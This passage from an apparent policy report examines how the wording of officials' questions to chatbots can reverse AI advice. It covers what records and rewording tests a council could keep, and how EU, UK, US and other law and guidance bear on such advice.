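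| Decision and reasons | The committee saw both recommendations and extended the scheme for six months while officers improve the estimate of eviction costs. |
| Access and deletion | Auditors can read the full text for six years. After that, the council keeps the hashes and test results. |

The committee would see from the list of attempts alone that the advice conflicted. The rewording test also shows that the "end" recommendation was not a rare accident, because the "Is it advisable" wording produced it in 60 of 100 runs. If each wording had been run only ten times, with the same shares, the interval for the excess would include zero, and the record would have to include the caveat that chance might explain the difference.

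The entry on human changes follows a proposal by Hopkins in *When AI writes the first draft, public bodies still own the record*. Hopkins, who has worked in British policing and safeguarding, argues that public bodies should keep the model's draft as well as the final text, and show who changed what. If staff correct a tool's mistakes without recording them, the files won't show them and managers may conclude that the tool is reliable. Hopkins also wants public bodies to count how often staff restore missing context, rewrite conclusions or reject a draft.

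The council may sometimes have to skip a step. Ojewale and colleagues' design includes waivers, which record who allowed an exception, why, and any time limit. If the committee met before anyone could run the rewording test, a waiver would at least show that the test had not been run and who had accepted its absence.

### Privacy, cost and unread files

Keeping a complete record can conflict with protecting privacy. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026) used records from an American consumer finance regulator. The researchers did not release the raw prompts, answers or records. Others can check the calculations, but the researchers don't claim that anyone else can replay the exchanges.

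The council can probably keep the whole briefing on the rent scheme because it contains few personal details, but a household's application for help may describe debts, illness or violence. Ojewale and colleagues suggest a main log with hashes and redacted summaries that points to fuller records under stricter access. Once the council deletes those fuller records, nobody can replay the exchange or reword the question. The council should therefore run any rewording test before the deletion date and keep the numerical results, which needn't identify anyone.

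Storing the record costs little. The 500 answers in the rewording test would take up about 1.5 megabytes if each were 500 words long, and the council needs to store the briefing only once. Staff time costs more because someone has to write the paraphrases, check their meaning and read a sample of the answers. The council must log whatever the law requires, but it can reserve the full record for advice that reaches a committee or affects someone's benefits or home, and an automatic log is enough for a tidied-up email.

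A fixed intake form would reduce the work further, because the council could test it on a sample of cases whenever the form or the model changes, instead of writing new paraphrases for every decision.

An auditor can also have a full record and fail to check it. Arslan (2026) tested this in *Audit Without Verification* with a simulated supply chain run by six AI agents. Arslan planted a fault at one step, each agent filed a report, and another model had to identify where the fault had started. The reports could include the agents' suspicions as well as what they had observed.

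In the chains run by GPT-4.1 mini, 95% of the steps that the auditing model named were ones an agent had suggested. When no agent had suggested the right step, the auditing model found it only 4.1% of the time from the reports, compared with 60.3% from the original documents. Deleting only the line with each agent's suspicion raised accuracy from the reports in these cases to 45.2%. But when an agent had suggested the right step, the deletion lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7%.

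These auditors were models, and people might behave differently. Still, the council could easily keep evidence and conclusions in separate parts of the record. The auditor could then read the briefing and the answers and form a view before opening the officer's reasons. The council could also have someone outside the department rerun a few randomly chosen cases every quarter while the systems are still available. If nobody has the time to do this, a record short enough that someone will read it is more useful than a full one.

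### Proposed designs

Several designs already produce much of this record automatically. *Policy-as-Skill* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) packages a written policy as a small program with a version number. Each package specifies which documents the model may consult, what evidence it must cite, which answers it may give, when a person must review the case and what to do if evidence is missing. It also lists what the log must contain, including evidence identifiers, hashes, versions and times. If the council changed its eligibility rules, it would issue a new version, and old decisions would remain linked to the old one.

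An audit log can be complete even when almost half the decisions it records are wrong. One study compared 13 methods on 600 tasks about policies, using a small Gemma 4 model. The version with audit checks filled in every required field and cited only documents that the system had retrieved, but its decisions were correct on 53.8% of the tasks. Always answering "needs review" would have been correct on 272 tasks, or 45.3%.

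Adding fixed rules that could override the model raised accuracy to 61.2%. The rules corrected 181 wrong decisions but made 137 correct ones wrong. Accuracy rose by 59 percentage points on tasks about conflicts between policies, where the right answer was always "needs review", but fell by 23 points on tasks about classifying risks. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues conclude that a council or company should apply fixed rules only where a policy is explicit.

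The evidence for the design is still weak. The policies were 11 short texts written for research, one expert set the correct answers, and the team had developed the system using errors on the same tasks. The team also didn't reword any tasks, so the study can't show whether two officers who worded the same case differently would get the same decision.

*Policy-Aware Generative AI for Safe, Auditable Data Access Governance* (Al Mandalawi et al., 2025) describes a similar system that decides whether staff may use a dataset. It logs the request, the policies cited, the decision, the model settings and the time. In 13 of 14 test cases, the decision stayed the same across five runs with different seeds. The test set was very small, and the inputs were identical in each run, so the check did not test paraphrasing.

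That system also has fixed rules, such as refusing any request without a stated purpose. An officer's phrasing can still affect the decision, because the model first has to extract the purpose from the request. An auditor can detect this only if the log includes what the model extracted as well as the final decision.

NovaFabric can record any kind of agent, and it signs and dates its records. By default, the agent keeps working if the recording fails, so that a fault in the recorder never interrupts it. That suits a software company, but for advice on people's homes, the council would want the system to make no recommendation unless it has saved the request. The council would also have to add fields for the rewording test and its baseline, which neither Policy-as-Skill nor the data access system includes.

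## What do law and official guidance require of public bodies?

The main rules in the European Union, Britain, the United States and Canada don't expressly require public bodies to check whether AI advice changes when someone rewords the question. Some require logs, consistency tests or honest reasons, which could help people challenge decisions. The strictest duties mostly cover decisions about individuals, so advice on whether a whole scheme should continue often falls outside them.

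### Which advice does the EU AI Act cover?

Most duties in the EU's 2024 AI Act apply to high-risk systems. The text from the Council of the European Union lists the uses that make a system high-risk, including granting or withdrawing public benefits, examining asylum claims and helping judges apply the law. The council in the invented case is British, so the Act doesn't bind it. A similar council in Germany could probably ask its chatbot whether to extend a rent subsidy scheme without triggering these duties, because the question is about policy, not whether a particular household qualifies.

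If the German council set up the same chatbot to assess households' applications, that use would probably be high-risk. The council could then have the duties of a provider, the Act's term for the supplier, because it had given a general-purpose tool a high-risk purpose.

The Act covers high-risk systems even if they only advise and an official decides. It exempts systems that pose no significant risk and don't profile people, such as those that only prepare an assessment and don't materially influence the outcome. But a summary can influence an outcome without recommending anything. Medical students in the MedPerturb study often changed their advice after reading AI-written summaries. A chatbot that summarises applications may therefore not qualify for the exemption, even if its supplier argues that it only prepares the decision.

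| Article | What it requires for high-risk systems | Would it reveal an effect of wording? |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system can record events automatically | Only with further tests, and only if the log includes the prompt |
| 14 | People can understand, monitor and override the system | Only if they try other wordings |
| 15 | The system is accurate and robust, and resists errors and inconsistencies | Yes, if the supplier's tests include rewordings |
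| 19 and 26 | Suppliers and users keep the logs they control for at least six months | Same limits as Article 12 |
| 86 | People whom a decision harms can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were | Probably not |

Article 12 specifies the minimum contents of a log only for systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces. Those logs must include the input that led to a match. For benefits systems, the Act requires logs that help detect risks and monitor the system. A regulator could argue that a log without the prompt can't serve these purposes, but the text doesn't settle the point.

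The six-month minimum may also be too short. In the model record for the rent case, the officer asked the chatbot on 12 January, and the committee extended the scheme for six months beyond March. If the Act applied and no other rule required longer storage, the council could delete the logs in July, before the committee next considered the scheme.

### Does Article 14 target inconsistency?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act never mentions prompts, wording or consistency, so there is little basis for citing it, as some researchers do, as a rule against inconsistent answers to reworded questions. Its closest passage requires that overseers be able to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", but an overseer who sees only one fluent answer cannot tell that another wording would have reversed it. Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay alert to their own tendency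 to over-rely on the system, which may prompt them to look for a second answer but doesn't oblige them to.

Articles 9 and 15 fit the researchers' claim better. Under Article 9, tests must ensure that a system performs consistently for its intended purpose, and the supplier must set the metrics and thresholds in advance. Article 15 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to inconsistencies, particularly those caused by their interaction with people. An official's choice of words is part of that interaction, so a regulator could reasonably expect suppliers to test their systems with paraphrases.

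Under Article 13 of the Act, suppliers must also tell users about known circumstances that may affect a system's accuracy or robustness. A supplier that had measured a large effect of wording would find it hard to justify leaving it out of the instructions, even though it could argue that the Act is about consistent performance rather than identical answers. Accuracy can hold steady while many answers change, as it did in Ganesh and colleagues' medical test.

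Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, questions whether human oversight can secure accountability at all. Santoro argues that reviewers often see only outputs, after someone else has chosen the system's objectives and trade-offs, and that public bodies should set limits on a system before they buy it. This approach works better for a standing instruction to favour prudent budgeting than for the wording of an officer's question, which a council can't settle at the time of purchase unless it also standardises the questions officers ask.

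### Dates after the Digital Omnibus

Most of these duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start date for the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The delay covers Articles 9, 12 to 15, 19 and 26. The stated reasons are that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

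If a high-risk system is in use before December 2027 and its design doesn't change significantly, the supplier and the public body using it have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

It is unclear whether anyone can rely on the right to an explanation before December 2027. The right applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, and the Omnibus didn't postpone it. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027. The European Commission's guidance on classification was also still a draft in August 2026, according to Kowalski (2026), a partner at the law firm DAC Beachcroft. The Act had set a deadline of February 2026 for the final version.

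Organisations that use AI, including ordinary chatbots that officials consult about policy, must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. The law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), explains that the Commission had proposed dropping this duty, but the European Parliament insisted on keeping it in a milder form. A council in the EU could help to meet the duty by showing officers how a chatbot's answer can change when they reword a question.

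### When does advice become an automated decision?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. This right has exceptions, but under some of them people can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. Article 22 does not apply when an official makes a real choice.

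The EU's Court of Justice limited this way of avoiding the rules in the 2023 SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores and left the decisions to lenders. The court held that calculating a score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to a chatbot's assessment of a household's application if officials nearly always follow that assessment. It wouldn't apply to a decision on whether to extend the rent scheme, which isn't based on anyone's personal data.

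In 2025, the court decided what kind of explanation people can expect. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to a clear account of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complex formula wouldn't be enough. It added that explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough.

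This is the closest that European case law on automated decisions comes to a rewording test. Such an explanation compares the actual result with the result for changed data, and a rewording test does the same for changed words. But the judgment concerns changes in personal data, so it doesn't require anyone to try another wording. Neither judgment expressly requires organisations to keep prompts, although without them it would be hard to explain the procedure actually applied.

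Under the 2025 law that replaced Britain's version of Article 22, the question is whether a human was meaningfully involved in the decision. Approving a recommendation without considering it might not count as meaningful involvement.

### Official guidance

| Rule or guidance | Does it cover advice to an official? | Must the body keep the prompt? | Must it test rewordings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Yes, if a tool significantly influences decisions that affect the public. Mandatory for central departments, voluntary for councils | No, it requires a public description of each tool | No |
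| UK AI Playbook (2025) | Yes | It sets no fixed rule | No |
| US budget office memorandum M-25-21 (2025) | Yes, if the output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on rights or safety | Not expressly | It requires tests before use, but not of wording specifically |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Yes, including systems that only assist an official with a decision about a client | It requires records of decisions, but not prompts specifically | It requires tests for bias, but not of wording specifically |
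| German federal guidelines (2025) | Yes | Results must be traceable | They advise officials to try several prompts |

The German guidelines come closest to requiring a rewording test, but they leave each authority to decide which steps can use AI without making the result untraceable. AlgorithmWatch also criticises the British Playbook, whose instruction to officials to "review and validate AI outputs" assumes that the reviewer can tell what the AI contributed. The Swiss government's AI competence centre requires officials to be able to justify any decision based on a chatbot's results, but AlgorithmWatch would like it to explain how.

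Some official advice on writing prompts may make answers less reliable. AlgorithmWatch found that guidance and training courses often recommend adding context, such as the name of the minister who will read the briefing. In its own test with two politicians' emails, changing the recipient and the stated concern reversed the model's assessment of the evidence.

Guidance can also omit the tools that officials use most. The Australian state of New South Wales has a formal framework for assessing government AI projects, but it doesn't cover commercial tools that an agency uses without customising them, according to *Mapping AI's role in NSW governance* (2025). The framework therefore wouldn't apply when an officer puts a policy question to an ordinary commercial chatbot. Many government workers the researcher contacted either didn't know about the framework or were uncomfortable discussing it.

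### Equal treatment, real reasons and the chance to object

Older principles of public law apply whether or not an official used AI. Public bodies should treat like cases alike, give the real reasons for their decisions and let people contest those decisions. Paraphrase sensitivity can undermine all three principles.

The problem for equal treatment is clearest when officials decide about individuals. Suppose two families have the same income, rent and savings, but their officers phrase the question to the chatbot differently. If only one family gets help, nothing about the families justifies the difference. In the Gallaher case of 2018, the UK Supreme Court held that unequal treatment isn't a separate ground for overturning a decision in English law, but it can show that a decision was irrational. Equal treatment is harder to apply to the decision on whether to extend the whole rent scheme,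 because the council makes that decision only once and it affects all 600 households.

US law lets courts set aside federal agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious." In State Farm (1983), the Supreme Court required agencies to examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts and their decision. Under the earlier Chenery cases, courts judge a decision on the reasons the agency gave at the time, so they review a chatbot's advice only through those reasons. The standard doesn't require agencies to test whether rewording a prompt changes the advice, and a judge might never see the prompt, because courts often leave internal deliberations out of the record.

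People can contest a decision only if they know what it was based on. A tenant in the rent case can dispute the estimated cost of evictions if the committee's papers include it, but she can't object to the wording of the officer's question or to a standing instruction to favour prudent budgeting unless someone discloses them.

### Is a decision defective if a paraphrase reverses the advice?

Suppose the council ends the rent scheme after the chatbot answers the question that begins "Is it advisable". The committee reports that an AI analysis recommended this and repeats the reasons the analysis gave. A tenant then learns that another officer asked "Should the council extend the rent subsidy scheme" and received the opposite recommendation.

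The tenant can argue that the wording of the question may have decided the outcome, even though it is irrelevant to the cost of evictions or the need for homes. She can also argue that the report misled the committee by presenting the recommendation as the result of an analysis, when an equally reasonable question would have produced the opposite recommendation. In planning cases, English courts can overturn a council's decision if an officer's report seriously misled the members on a material point, and a judge might apply similar reasoning here.

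The council can reply that courts don't ask where an idea came from. A different consultant might also have given different advice, and nobody would call the council's decision unlawful for that reason alone. Public law usually allows a range of reasonable choices, and both extending the scheme and building new homes could fall within it. The committee also never considered the wording, so it is hard to say that the committee took an irrelevant matter into account.

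The council's reply justifies the choice itself but not the way the report presented the advice. Councillors can question a consultant and know that another consultant might disagree, but they are less likely to know that the same chatbot would have given a different recommendation if the question had been reworded. The decision is therefore most open to challenge if the committee gave weight to the recommendation without knowing how easily rewording could change it. The tenant's case is much weaker if the committee saw both recommendations, as in the model record.

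### Do independent reasons cure the defect?

An official may argue that the chatbot made no difference because the briefing alone justified ending the scheme. This argument has some force in English law because, since 2015, judges have normally had to refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome would have been substantially the same without the flaw.

But reasons that look independent of the chatbot can still come from it. If the officer had no view before asking, the chatbot may have supplied both the recommendation and the reasons the officer now gives. The officer may sincerely believe those reasons, and they may all be true, but the chatbot would have supplied equally good reasons for extending the scheme if the officer had used the other wording.

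Courts are also wary of reasons given late. In the Ermakov case of 1995, which concerned a homeless family, the Court of Appeal refused to let Westminster council replace the reason in its decision letter with a different one it gave after the case went to court. A council that cited a chatbot's recommendation in its report might face similar resistance if it later claimed to have relied only on the briefing.

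The best evidence that the officer reached a view independently is a note of it made before they asked the question. If the officer had already decided to recommend ending the scheme, for reasons that appear in the briefing, the wording of the question probably made no difference. If the officer was leaning towards extension and changed their mind after reading the answer, reasons given later do little to fix the problem. When there is no such note, the council could retake the decision by putting both recommendations to the committee. The court cases all predate chatbots, so it is uncertain how judges will apply them.

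### Prompts as public records

Without records, outsiders often can't tell whether a chatbot influenced a decision. In April 2025, the Trump administration announced tariffs that seemed to follow a simple formula, and several chatbots gave the same formula when asked how to solve trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch cites this as a possible case of chatbot influence but acknowledges that the influence can't be proved.

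Freedom of information laws can give outsiders access to the prompts that officials use. New Scientist used them to obtain seven fairly simple prompts from Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. Kyle had asked which podcasts to appear on, why small British businesses were slow to adopt AI and what "digital inclusion" means. An outsider who has the full text of such a prompt can reword it and see whether a current model's answer changes, even if the original model is no longer available.

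The government later refused broader requests as "vexatious", which in British law can mean that a request creates work out of proportion to its value. That argument may be reasonable if a department has to search years of mixed chats by hand, but it would be much weaker if the department's software filed each exchange with the decision it concerned.

A right to see official prompts also has little effect if a ministry can classify a minister's chatbot use as private. AlgorithmWatch asked for prompts that the German chancellor, digital minister and research minister had written in their official capacities. The digital ministry denied that Karsten Wildberger had used chatbots as minister, and the research ministry gave a similar answer about Dorothee Bär. The chancellery's reply was overdue when AlgorithmWatch published its findings. Wildberger has described asking a chatbot for two or three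 more ideas, often over four or five rounds, and AlgorithmWatch finds it hard to see how this could be separate from his work as minister.

English councils must also list the background papers that the responsible officer thinks a committee report relied on to a material extent, and let the public inspect them. This duty may require councils to disclose prompts even if nobody has requested them. A chatbot exchange that supplied the main recommendation could reasonably count as a background paper, although the law long predates chatbots and leaves the judgment to the officer.

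### The AlgorithmWatch guidelines

AlgorithmWatch published more practical guidelines in 2026. Helming and Marsh, in *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, ask officials to treat every chatbot output as a first draft that reflects choices they didn't make, and to show how they challenged or accepted those choices. Organisations should also review and discuss their experiences together. The guidelines turn these principles into seven steps:

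1. Decide whether the chatbot could affect the goals, interests, options or reasons behind a decision. Copying figures into a table usually wouldn't count.
2. Name one person who is responsible for the use of the chatbot and another who checks it.
3. Make sure that both know the risks.
4. Challenge the answers by varying the prompts and by consulting experts and other sources.
5. Keep a short record of what the chatbot contributed, what the official accepted and which alternatives they considered.
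6. Have the second person check the record, and repeat the earlier steps if it isn't good enough.
7. Review samples regularly as a team.

The guidelines are more useful than most official guidance because they cover policy advice and specify what the checker should look for. The checker should send work back if its record doesn't show the prompts, the checks and the changes. The guidelines also warn that when several officials get similar answers, the similarity may reflect the chatbot's shared influence rather than independent agreement.

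The guidelines' main test, the swap test, is less suitable for detecting sensitivity to wording because it changes the context as well as the words. The official asks a similar question with a different stated concern or audience and compares the recommendations, which can reveal flattery or bias. In the guidelines' example, the chatbot recommends congestion pricing when asked about the best way to reduce traffic congestion, but recommends more public transport when the official adds the aim of limiting costs for low-income commuters. This difference isn't necessarily a fault, because a new aim can justify a new answer.

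The swap test also doesn't require repeat runs, so an official could attribute a difference to the audience when it is due to chance alone. The council could fix this by adding a few paraphrases with the same facts to step 4 and running each at least twice. For a decision as large as the rent scheme, the council would still need the fuller test.

### Prompts as commons

Mushkani proposes a more ambitious remedy, in which public bodies would keep their standing prompts in a shared, versioned collection. The collection would record who wrote each prompt, which values it promotes and why anyone changed it. In the most open version, any registered contributor could propose a prompt. In a stricter version, maintainers would review proposals against a published checklist. In the strictest, designated community organisations could also block a prompt during a review.

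This would let tenants object to an instruction such as "favour prudent budgeting" before it shaped any advice. The pilot's checklist also required at least one opposing prompt for use in deliberation, which could help counter a slanted question. Procurement documents could cite a particular version, so a council would know which instructions its supplier had installed.

The evidence for the proposal is thin. In the pilot, twelve people from six community groups rated, on a seven-point scale, how acceptable the model's answers were to their group. The average was 4.35 for a single author's prompt, 4.92 for the reviewed collection and 5.48 when organisations could also block prompts. These differences may not hold elsewhere, because the pilot had only two raters per group and tested one model on 50 short dilemmas. The time needed to fix harmful outputs fell from about 30 hours to 6, but the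 incidents were simulated, so the figures don't measure how quickly a real public body would respond.

The proposal also does little to control how officers word their own questions, so two officers with the same approved instructions could still get opposite recommendations. The pilot used paraphrases to enlarge its collection but didn't report whether they changed the model's answers.

Mushkani discusses several objections. Published prompts may help people manipulate the system, and well-funded groups may dominate the collection. Groups that can block prompts may make the advice so cautious that it no longer recommends anything. Compromise answers can hide who would lose from a policy. To limit manipulation, Mushkani suggests that public bodies publish each prompt's authors and history but restrict access to the full text. Restricting access would protect security but make it harder for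 a tenant to test the prompt, so the council would need an independent auditor with full access.

### Would these duties push use out of sight?

Officials may object that such duties slow down work that is already difficult and bureaucratic. Many use chatbots to save time, and having a named person check the output, keeping a written record and trying several wordings use up some of the time saved. AlgorithmWatch replies that safeguards and the friction they cause are part of democracy. The first step of AlgorithmWatch's guidelines matters because this reply is convincing for a decision about 600 households' rent but not for a two-line email.

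More seriously, officials may switch to tools that keep no official record. The Joint Research Centre found in interviews that civil servants already often use commercial chatbots outside official channels. If the approved chatbot logs every question but officials can use a personal phone without logging, strict rules will mainly affect those who follow them. Officials who expect their questions to appear in a newspaper may also stop asking the approved chatbot awkward but useful ones, such as what would happen if the council ended the scheme tomorrow.

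AlgorithmWatch asks whether documentation changes behaviour or just creates paperwork, and there is little evidence either way. A council can give staff less reason to hide their chatbot use by logging it automatically, asking for written reasons only when advice could affect a decision, and making the approved chatbot at least as good as the free ones. It can also let auditors read exploratory questions without publishing them all.
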